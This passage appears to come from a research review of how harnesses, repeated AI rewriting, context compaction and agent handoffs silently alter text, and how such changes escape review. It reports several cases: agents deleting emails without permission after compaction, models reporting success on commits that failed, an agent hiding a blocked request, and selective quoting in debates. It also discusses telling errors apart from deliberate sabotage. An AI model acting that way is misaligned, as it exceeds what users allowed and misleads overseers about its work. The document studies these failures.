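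Rerunning old commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only recorded what arrived. They used the original program's rules to decide whether a difference mattered, since two different texts can mean the same thing to a program. They focused on 11,982 commands that contained something the software might mishandle, such as code, backslashes or long text. Of these, 10.0% arrived with a different meaning. Among commands that went through Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% did.

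Most of the silent damage in the Bash tool came from pairs of backslashes, which the software merged into one. In Python, two backslashes inside quotation marks stand for a single real one, while `\n` stands for a line break. Take this command:

```
print("C:\\new")
```

With its backslashes intact, the command prints `C:\new`. With one backslash missing, it prints `C:` on one line and `ew` on the next, without an error. In 80.7% of the recorded cases with merged backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error. The software also cut off very long commands, but these failed visibly.

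The agent's log doesn't show the cause, because it contains the command as the model wrote it, not as the program received it. In 426 cases, a command failed because the receiving program could not parse it. Yang and colleagues attribute 306 of these failures to software that had changed a valid command, 84 to the model, and 36 to another program that the command had started. When they gave a language model the logs of 102 failures and asked what was responsible, it attributed 97 to the agent's model. Human reviewers, with some help from test runs, attributed 56 of the same failures to the software.

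A repair test supports this explanation. The researchers took failed benchmark runs and repeated the same actions, fixing only the faulty step, for example by passing the command in a file. This turned 137 of the 173 failures with a changed command into successes, but none of the 187 failures with an unchanged command.

These proportions depend heavily on the setup. One fault, cut-off commands, accounts for 253 of the 306 failures. On Linux, more than 160,000 Codex commands arrived exactly as written, though some other harnesses changed commands there too.

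Software can also change quoted text and web addresses after a model writes them. In one test, 13 models had to save a code change with a commit message (a short note describing the change) that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the software removed or misread the quotation marks, and only one of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the model reported success anyway. Yang and colleagues also tested programs that offer tools to agents from different companies. One program, which fetches web pages, changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash without reporting a problem.

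The study can't measure how often models supply a wrong value, because it treats whatever the model wrote as the intended call. "Serrena Williams" would count as correct if the misspelling came through unchanged. The 84 failures it attributes to models are only those where the model's text broke the rules of the command language, so they wouldn't include a miscopied account number.

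## Does text drift further each time a model rewrites it?

People usually run a document through a language model more than once when editing it. A user may ask for a dozen changes over several weeks, and each edit starts from the text the previous one produced. If the third edit alters a figure and nobody notices, the model will treat the new figure as the original during the fourth.

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft Research, simulates this kind of work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, cookery and sheet music, and had 19 models make 20 edits in a row to each document.

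### The ledger test

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A *round trip* with it goes like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no record of the first, it receives those files and merges them into a single ledger in date order.
3. Software compares the new ledger with the original.

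A perfect model would return the original ledger, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each task. The rebuilt ledger, errors included, is the input for the next round trip, which uses a different pair of instructions, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. A full run has ten round trips, or 20 edits. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs are repeated.

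The *reconstruction score* after $k$ edits is

$$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

Here $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k/2$ round trips, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 1, which the paper reports as a percentage. Each field has its own program for calculating similarity. The one for recipes gives 40% of the weight to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g can lower the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not lower it.

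| Model | Score after 2 edits (%) | After 10 edits (%) | After 20 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the first figure as corruption of 25% of the content. This is shorthand for a drop in a weighted score, where the points lost for each error depend on its weight, and not a count of wrong words. A short trial would have been a poor guide to the final result, since Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

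Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models still scored at least 98% on it after 20 edits, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on documents with many repeated phrases and somewhat worse on ordinary prose. Models copy repetitive strings of digits badly, but a table that repeats its field names in every row still has different entries to mark the place, which a long run of the same digit lacks.

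Scores fell more on longer documents. In a test across five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. After two edits, the gap was 7 points. In the main experiment, each model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it didn't need. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

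Laban and colleagues found that four GPT models' final scores were about 6 points lower on average with a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code than without it. The models could have moved ledger entries with a short program, which would have left the text of each entry unchanged, but they more often wrote the files out themselves. The two models that ran code most often lost about 3 points each, and the other two lost 8 or 9. This only weakly suggests that running code helps, since the test covered just four models. An agent that edits by search and replace would leave the rest of the file unchanged.

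### Rare failures and wrong entries

The average score falls smoothly, but the scores of most individual runs don't. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. About 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failures. Its smaller drops together lowered the score by about 3 points per run, compared with 19 for the critical failures. A document can therefore come through ten edits almost intact and then lose a large part of its content in the next two.

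Some of this pattern may come from the scoring. If one misplaced symbol stops the software from recognising a whole group of entries, a small error will be scored as a large loss. Laban and colleagues tested their programs against unusual cases, though they accept that some errors probably remain.

They also separated missing content from wrong content by counting elements such as ledger entries or ingredients:

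$$\text{deletion} = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{original}}},\, 1\right) \qquad \text{corruption} = (1 - \text{score}) - \text{deletion}$$

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 entries and a score of 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the lost score and corruption for 0.2. By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage from the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% of the damage from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

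If those shares also hold for the final scores, GPT-4o lost about 60 points to deletion and 25 to corruption, while Opus 4.6 lost about 7 and 20. By this estimate, the stronger model deleted far less and did not put more wrong content into documents. Its remaining errors are harder to notice, because wrong amounts don't make a ledger shorter the way missing entries do. The contrast between the models may be less sharp than the counts suggest, because if a model deletes one entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the formula records only corruption. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, deletion made up between 28% and 43% of them for every model.

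### What the score leaves out

DELEGATE-52's scoring software ignores changes that preserve meaning, such as giving the same quantity in a different unit or reordering the ingredients, so a document can score 100% without matching the original character for character. A low score means the model failed to return the original, unless the software misread the document. But the scores don't measure how much harmless rewording took place.

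Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* made the same point in May 2026, describing the benchmark as a stress test of meaning, not of style, formatting or user satisfaction. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the paper's top five models, and under 1% for Python. Microsoft also argues that the basic harness does not represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. This is reasonable, but the note gives no measurements of such products.

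Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test on newer models. They would probably do better, because scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

### The telephone game

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last version is often very different from the first. Researchers imitate the game by repeatedly feeding a model's output back in as its next input. They usually ask the model to paraphrase or translate the text, so the wording has to change, and they study whether the meaning survives and what kind of wording the text ends up with.

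In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back, the story was still recognisable after two rounds, though the slabs had become a single slab. After ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000. By round 50, the fine had become compensation, and by round 100, the compensation had gone to a small car that had hit a rock and caused an explosion. The figure of 50,000 was one of the few original details left, but it was no longer the value of the car.

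Text drifts badly when a model repeatedly translates it into another language and back. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each statement in the new text against the original. On news articles, Llama lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. With French and a temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or modify details also slowed the loss. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may preserve meaning for longer.

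A change too small to notice in one pass can become large if every pass changes the text in the same direction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of text as it passed from model to model. The texts drifted towards particular values of these properties, called *attractors*, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Repeated paraphrases of scientific findings could drift in a similar way. Belem and colleagues found that a single paraphrase was more likely to raise the certainty of a claim than to lower it, but they did not test repeated paraphrasing.

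A single revision can also change a text considerably. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* used essays that people had written and revised before language models became available. When a model revised the essays in response to human feedback, it made large changes to their content and meaning. In a randomised study with 50 participants, those who wrote with a model's help produced similar changes and reported that the essays were less creative and not in their own voice. Feedback on an essay usually calls for some change in content, so these results are more about the writer's control over the text than about how accurately a model copies.

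### Where the wording settles

Text that is rewritten repeatedly can settle into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar versions. One original sentence described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a way to stop 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o mini's seventh and ninth versions replaced this metaphor with "dominating the minority", and its eighth used "overpowering the minority".

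The researchers measured this alternation by calculating the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each version and the one two rounds earlier. They subtracted the average distance from 1, so perfect alternation scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. Repeatedly polishing paragraphs and translating text back and forth produced similar cycles.

A model that has to paraphrase cannot return the text unchanged, so if it strongly prefers two phrasings, it will tend to alternate between them. The new versions also became steadily easier for a model to predict, even when several different models took turns. The texts were therefore moving towards wording to which language models in general assign high probability. The same preference for likely wording leads a model to "correct" an unusual word when copying. The procedure encouraged this drift to some extent,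 because the researchers generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one.

This kind of drift slows down as the model runs out of words to replace. Suppose a text has 100 words, ten of them unusual. In each pass, the model has a 20% chance of replacing each remaining unusual word, and it never replaces the other 90 or restores an original word. On average, two words have changed after one pass, about seven after five, and about nine after ten. The text is then nearly stable, but it has lost most of the words that distinguished it.

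Content loss doesn't always level off like this. In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 edits. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 edits, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100, so the damage slowed but did not stop. Varied instructions seem to keep the damage going. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair of instructions ten times, it ended at about 87%, compared with about 67% when the instructions varied. Accuracy can also level off because so little accurate content remains. In the telephone study's hardest chain, which passed through four other languages on every round, the original supported only about 5% of the statements after ten rounds and 4% after 100.

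### When an agent summarises its own instructions

Agents rewrite their instructions as well as their documents. When an agent's context is nearly full, the harness usually has the model summarize the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. This process, called *compaction*, has to leave things out, and it may omit an instruction that exists nowhere else.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", and in 30 sessions it deleted emails without permission. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75.

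Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summaries may also have caused problems by misstating the task. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

In a larger test with contexts of about 100,000 tokens, the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. The judge, GPT-5.4, accepted any wording with the same meaning, so the exact words survived at most that often. GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% of the instructions in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. Some contexts were many unrelated conversations joined together, so an instruction from the first could easily look out of date. But even in 126 cases from real programming tasks, which the researchers had not joined together, no method kept more than 28.6%.

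Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran recent models in OpenCode on long tasks, including two that required the agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The prompt for those two tasks contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. A later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one dropped, because the rule is no longer in the model's context.

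The scores did not reflect the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have very large contexts, performance hardly changed when the harness compacted more often. An agent can reread its own files to find out what it has built, but it could not recover the rules that way because they were only in the prompt. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

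Exact details are easily lost for a similar reason. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose precise numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, because general statements take less space. A summary might say that a drug works against several related proteins but omit the measurements of how well it works against each. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the result of repeated compression "summarization drift" and says it ends in a generic version of the agent's history.

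In at least one test, however, summarising more often did not keep increasing the loss. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) had an agent collect 12 facts from a long document while repeatedly replacing its notes with a summary. The agent lost roughly half of the facts no matter how often it summarised. An agent that kept the full text in an archive and looked facts up when needed recalled about 95%.

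Summaries can also change how certain or important something seems. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a compacted context is a new text in a different voice, where an open question may read as settled. Some harnesses warn the agent about this. Claude Code tells it which recent messages are "kept verbatim", that the summary may be out of date, and where to find the full transcript.

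### When one agent briefs another

The same losses occur when one agent writes instructions or a report for another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways a handoff can weaken a restriction. Shortening a message can turn an order to stop into a caveat. Passing an unresolved approval to the next agent can turn a duty assigned to a named person into an optional check.

A handoff can also omit that something went wrong. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one agent sent another to find growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the second agent, which did not report this, so the first kept sending it back. Telling agents to report such failures helped only a little.

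Better instructions may not be enough, because the writer of a note doesn't always know what will matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains in which each agent inherited a note from the last, and some rules took several agents to work out. The notes contained conclusions but left out unexplained observations that a later agent could have combined with its own. Passing on the full record worked best, followed by a longer summary. More elaborate instructions to the writer did not make up for a short summary.

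*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) estimates how much performance is lost overall when a task is divided into steps that pass text to one another. On a set of mathematics problems, dividing the work lowered the accuracy of three models from 2026 by an average of 23 percentage points, and that of three older, smaller models by 34. These figures include every kind of loss between steps, so they don't show how much is due to altered wording.

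## Why do altered copies escape human and automated review?

Someone may review an edited ledger with a wrong amount, or a summary that omits a rule, before the error does any harm, but there is reason to expect the review to fail. The altered text is fluent, so no awkward sentence draws attention. It means nearly the same as the original, so it fits what the reader expects. No program crashes and no error message appears. The reviewer also reads for sense instead of comparing characters, so they can miss the change.

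The explanation that nothing fails when a copy is altered applies to fewer cases than the others. If a coding agent miscopies the line it wants to replace, the harness usually rejects the edit, and a security key with one wrong letter stops working. A lease has no such check, so if a copy shortens the tenant's time to pay, the mistake may surface only when the landlord and tenant disagree about a late payment.

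### What readers notice

Fluent changes can make a text more appealing to reviewers. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) compared language models' edits with those of Wikipedia editors who had removed biased wording. In one case, the human editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while the models made that change and many others. Crowdworkers still strongly preferred the AI edits, and the paper suggests that the extra changes to grammar and style may have influenced them. However, they were judging neutrality and had not been asked to look for unrequested changes.

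Wrong quotations often, but not always, stay close to the original meaning. *Hallucination is the last thing you need* (2023) compared 20 legal quotations supplied by a model with the judgments they came from. One was verbatim, two were nearly so, 11 had a similar meaning in different words, and six had an unrelated meaning. A lawyer who knew the cases would have had a fair chance of catching the six unrelated quotations, but the 11 with a similar meaning would have seemed right. The sample is small and the model is old, so these proportions are weak evidence about current models.

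A changed claim can also seem right because the text around it agrees. In an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an AI editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent" water to "exactly 1.5 percent", which is easy to spot with the two versions side by side. The paper also considers an editor that notices the mismatch between "exactly" and the rest of the passage, then rewrites the rest to fit instead of restoring "roughly". A reader without the original might then find no inconsistency.

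Even people who have seen both versions may not trust their memory of the first. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Processing Information During Regressions*, software sometimes changed a word after the reader had passed it, so anyone who looked back saw a different one. When asked afterwards, all the participants said they had noticed changes, but many had thought that they misread the word the first time. They estimated that words had changed in anywhere from 2% to 60% of trials, when the true figure was at most 11%. A reviewer who half remembers "shall" and now reads "must" could easily assume that they misread it the first time.

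Nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, which would be to plant one-word changes in AI-edited documents and count how many reviewers find, with and without a marked-up comparison. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond the Chat* (2023), in which people edited 192 emails using several interfaces, most of which offered AI help. Annotators later found a major factual error in 12% of the finished emails. The rate was 14.8% for interfaces that included a chatbot and, if each interface accounted for the same number of emails, about 6% for the others. These were factual errors rather than copying errors, but the people editing the emails missed them.

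Knowing that an AI system wrote a text can make people edit it more. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revising AI-generated abstracts changed more of the text when they knew its origin, though they didn't necessarily find more errors.

### Citations that nobody opens

A quotation with a source beside it looks easy to check, which may be enough to stop people from checking it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw answers with one or five citations, and for some of them the links were random ones from other participants' questions.

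Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although they trusted random links less than relevant ones. They checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Checking took very little effort because hovering over a citation displayed its web address. The address would show that a website was irrelevant, but not that a word in a quotation had been changed.

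People who checked also trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The stakes were also low, since participants were paid two dollars to ask questions of their own choosing. A lawyer preparing a court filing has more reason to check, but the false quotations in court filings show that some lawyers don't.

Citations can help if they show readers the evidence. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's claims about a dataset. Its citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Participants tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation. The paper suggests that the window was easier to use than the code. By analogy, showing the original sentence next to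 a quotation should help more than linking to a long document, but the study did not test quotations.

### Why similarity scores miss the change

Organisations that process thousands of documents often use software to review them, and many automated checks measure meaning. Laban and colleagues tested how well such checks could replace the specialised scoring programs in DELEGATE-52, their benchmark of repeated document edits. They used several general methods to score 9,851 documents that models had tried to restore to their original form. In one, GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 100 how closely each document's meaning matched the original.

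They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between each method and the specialised scores. It is 1 if both put the documents in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-5.4 did best, with a $\rho$ of 0.634. But any method can tell that something is wrong with a document that has lost half its text, so the researchers also looked at about 4,600 harder cases in which the length had changed by no more than 20%. There, GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring this gives

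$$0.474^2 \approx 0.22$$

so the judge accounted for about 22% of the variation in the specialised ranking. This is the basis for the paper's statement that general methods capture at most 25% of the variance. The figure applies only to the harder cases, and the equivalent for the full sample is about 40%. BERTScore did worst on the harder cases, at 0.284, probably because it could read only the beginning of most documents.

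The AI judges and embedding methods tended to score damaged documents too high because the documents still looked much like the originals. The methods that compare surface text marked documents down for harmless changes. GPT-5.4 cost roughly $4 to $5 per 1,000 judgements, so using it throughout would have about doubled the cost of the experiment.

These results should be applied to exact copying with care, because the specialised scores also measure meaning. Edit distance scored lower in this comparison partly because it counts changes that preserve meaning, which a check on a copy should do. The study therefore shows that general methods measure meaning unreliably, but it does not measure how well they detect changed wording.

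Even a perfect judge of meaning would approve altered copies. It would give the same score to every text with the same meaning, so every faithful paraphrase would pass, although each is a failed copy. It also could not check a copy of a random key, which has no meaning to compare.

### AI checkers that look up the source

An AI checker can do better if it finds the source and compares the wording. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested this in *Who Checks the Citations?* by planting several kinds of citation error in excerpts from American appeal briefs. They created misquotations by having a model replace one or two words with synonyms. In one example, "specifically falls within those carve-outs" became "specifically resides within those exclusions".

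The checkers were AI agents that could search the web and a free archive of court decisions. The table shows the share of planted misquotations each agent found and its *precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct. Precision includes warnings about all kinds of error, because the agents did not label their warnings by type.

| Checker | Misquotations found (%) | Precision, all error types (%) |
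|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 16.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 71.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 missed very few misquotations, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, which used its own harness, missed more than a quarter of the misquotations, but about three in four of its warnings were correct. Precision would probably be lower on real filings, because half of the test excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. The misquotation figures are also rough, since they seem to rest on only about 40 cases.

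Most of the work was finding the right decision and passage. Of the errors of all kinds that GPT-5 missed, over a third were missed because it had used up its 30 steps. Given the text of the decision, ordinary software would have flagged every one of these synonyms. It would also have flagged some legitimate changes, since lawyers use square brackets to mark alterations, as in "[T]he parties". Someone would still have to check the results.

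### When quotations are the evidence

People increasingly rely on models to review material that is too long to read, such as the log of an agent's work. A person may see only the model's conclusion and a few quoted lines. Suppose an agent's rule was "Ask before deleting any file", but the reviewing model writes that the agent obeyed its rule to "ask before deleting important files". A person who reads only this would conclude that the agent was allowed to delete unimportant files without asking.

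Compaction makes an agent's report that it quoted a rule exactly less reliable. If a summary has replaced the original instructions, the agent can copy the summary exactly and still misquote the rule, and checking the quotation against the agent's current context would not reveal the error.

Researchers have dealt with altered quotations most directly in experiments on *debate*, where two models argue for different answers and a less-informed judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Software searched the story for each quotation and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified ones.

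Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, compared with 22% of cases when a single model argued for one answer. Of 16 judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, it was less accurate if the debaters could give only arguments, because a model defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. It was most accurate when they could give only quotations. However, removing the quotations also removed the software check, so the experiment doesn't show how much the check itself contributed.

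*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, debate helped less when the judge could see the source passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence, so accurate quotation matters more when the judge cannot see the passage.

The 2024 debate experiments also provide some of the few documented faults of this kind in AI reviewers. Judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite their instructions. The researchers also used a critic model to suggest improvements to the debaters' arguments, and they list its misquoting of the story as a remaining problem. They give no rate for either fault. A later study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), adapted the same system and told its judges that text in ordinary quotation marks is unverified.

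The software ignored capital letters and punctuation, so it would have treated these two sentences as identical:

> The guard said the prisoner was armed.
>
> The guard, said the prisoner, was armed.

Exact quotations can also mislead. In the clinical study, some quotations matched the guidelines but did not fully support the claims. In the debate experiments, a single model defending a wrong answer often quoted selectively and avoided passages that disproved its answer. In about three-quarters of the cases where human judges wrongly believed such a model, they had failed to get the key evidence from it. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which uses debate to identify scam videos, therefore treats a verified quotation as proof only of where the words came from, and its judge must still examine the original video.

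### Telling an error from a deliberate change

If a model changes MUST to SHOULD in a security specification, it may have made a copying error, or it may have weakened the requirement on purpose. The changed word is the same in both cases. Bayes' rule shows why one output settles so little:

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{change})} = \frac{P(\text{change} \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(\text{change} \mid \text{error})} \times \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{error})}$$

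The last fraction is the odds before anyone saw the change. If a careless model and a scheming one are equally likely to write SHOULD at that point, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Human misquotations can look like a model's. One brief in the legal study, written before language models were in common use, quoted the phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". Liu and colleagues list this as a typographical error, although a typing slip can't turn "abstract" into "theoretical". The change closely resembles the synonyms they used a model to insert, and a reader can't tell from the phrase whether the writer was careless or had a reason to change it.

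Repeated runs can show whether copying errors favor one direction. Suppose a model copies a contract 100 times, changes a 30-day notice period in 20 of the copies, and shortens it every time. If random errors were equally likely to shorten or lengthen the period, the chance that all 20 would shorten it would be $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, so the changes are clearly not random in that sense.

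A consistent direction in the changes is weak evidence of a purpose, because training gives models consistent preferences. The model may have seen more contracts that specify 14 days, for example. Marker changed "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven of its runs, and models that paraphrased scientific findings raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when the instructions allowed only grammatical corrections. It also found that heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

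A better test would keep the contract the same but tell the model that it works for the landlord in half of the runs and for the tenant in the other half. A habit of writing 14 days should shorten the notice period in both halves. If the model instead changed the period to favour whichever side it worked for, the change would depend on that side's interests. Even this would not prove a plan to deceive, because a model might have learned to favour its client without representing the change as a deception. If the experimenters found nothing, a model could still alter text in circumstances they had not recreated.

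Judging whether a model tried to do its task is easier than judging why it made a particular change. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps, and the model had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. Even among documents that scored below 20%, the share was 82.3%. This is good evidence that low scores mostly came from failed attempts rather than ignored instructions. It can't rule out sabotage, because a model that did the requested work but altered one figure on purpose would also count as having attempted the task.

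### Comparing the copy with its source

If the source still exists, software can compare it with the copy in moments and find the changed words, even when the copy reads fluently and its meaning is similar. This also makes it less urgent to determine whether a change was intentional, because the comparison finds it either way.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited interview transcripts to find out why another model had wrongly predicted people's answers. It had to support every claim about a transcript with a verbatim quotation. Software checked the quotations in both audits, which covered 453 wrong predictions and 782 participant-question pairs, and found no violations. An AI auditor can evidently quote accurately on a large scale, and the check meant readers did not have to take this on trust.

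According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule in September 2026 that would require a person to verify the quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

Comparison is harder when some changes are intentional. If a user asks a model to shorten a contract, comparison software will list hundreds of differences, and an exception the model dropped will be only one of them. The reference used for comparison may also be wrong, as it was in the DAISY Consortium's test.

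Altered copies are therefore most likely to escape review when people or programs don't keep the source or don't compare it with the copy. An agent may overwrite the only version of a ledger, or a harness may discard the instructions after summarising them. When a model quotes from memory, someone has to find the source before checking the quote, and it may be behind a paywall. In the legal study, 132 correct citations were missing from the free archive. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

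## What makes exact reproduction reliable?

Comparing a copy with its source catches errors only after the model has made them. Preventing them is safer, and the surest way is to have ordinary software do the copying.

### Copying by reference

In *copying by reference*, the model names the location of a passage and software inserts the text. Suppose a lease contains two sentences, which the software numbers before showing them to the model:

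```
1: The tenant may not sublet the flat.
2: The tenant shall pay £1,250 within 14 days of reciept of the landlord’s notice.
```

1. A user asks when the rent is due. The model writes "The lease says:" and a marker for sentence 2.
2. The software looks up where sentence 2 is in the original file. If one space separates the sentences, it starts at character 36, counting from 0, and ends just before character 115.
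3. The software copies those 79 characters into the answer.

The amount, the misspelling and the curly apostrophe are all reproduced exactly because the model never writes them. The model can still choose the wrong number. If it writes 1, the user gets a perfect copy of the rule on subletting. That mistake is obvious, but if the lease had an old payment clause and an amended one, choosing the wrong one would be easy to miss.

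Software should supply the position numbers, because models are bad at working them out. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested four open models on marking passages such as the names of people and places. Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.7 out of 100 on names when it had to work out character positions unaided, and 70.0 when the text included position numbers. It scored 81.7 when it wrote out the names instead, so numbering suits whole sentences better than single words.

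For longer passages, the evidence favours asking a model for line numbers over asking it to copy the text. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of answering clinical questions from British medical guidelines. One prompt told the model to copy the relevant sentences verbatim, and another asked only for line numbers. Line numbers gave the best results overall with both large and small models, though other methods had advantages on wordier documents. The scores measured how well each answer matched a reference answer, so they reflect the choice of passage as well as the accuracy of the copy. Selecting text by line can also leave out an exception that starts on the next line.

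Some companies build copying by reference into their model APIs. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits documents into sentences and has Claude cite them in a compact format. Software then converts each citation into the quoted text and its location. This makes the input slightly longer, but the quoted text isn't billed as output. Anthropic says the citations always point to locations within the provided documents.

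However, only the citation contains the exact wording. In one of the documentation's examples, the answer contains "water is essential" while the cited text is "Water is essential for life." So an application that needs a quotation must display the cited text. The interface also doesn't guarantee a citation for every requested value.

In an announcement by Anthropic (2025), one customer says the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. This is weak evidence about wording, since it comes from a single company and combines two kinds of problem. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, credits Matt Yeung with an earlier version of the idea called Deterministic Quoting, which took complex code to build.

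References can also stand for single values. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write basketball game reports with placeholders such as `visitor.city`, which software replaced with values such as "Portland". Over 99% of the references pointed to the right field. Depending on the model and prompt, up to 4% of the reports had at least one placeholder that the software could not fill. It printed "undefined" in those places, which is easy to see. People checked the finished texts about 20% faster when they could see where each value came from.

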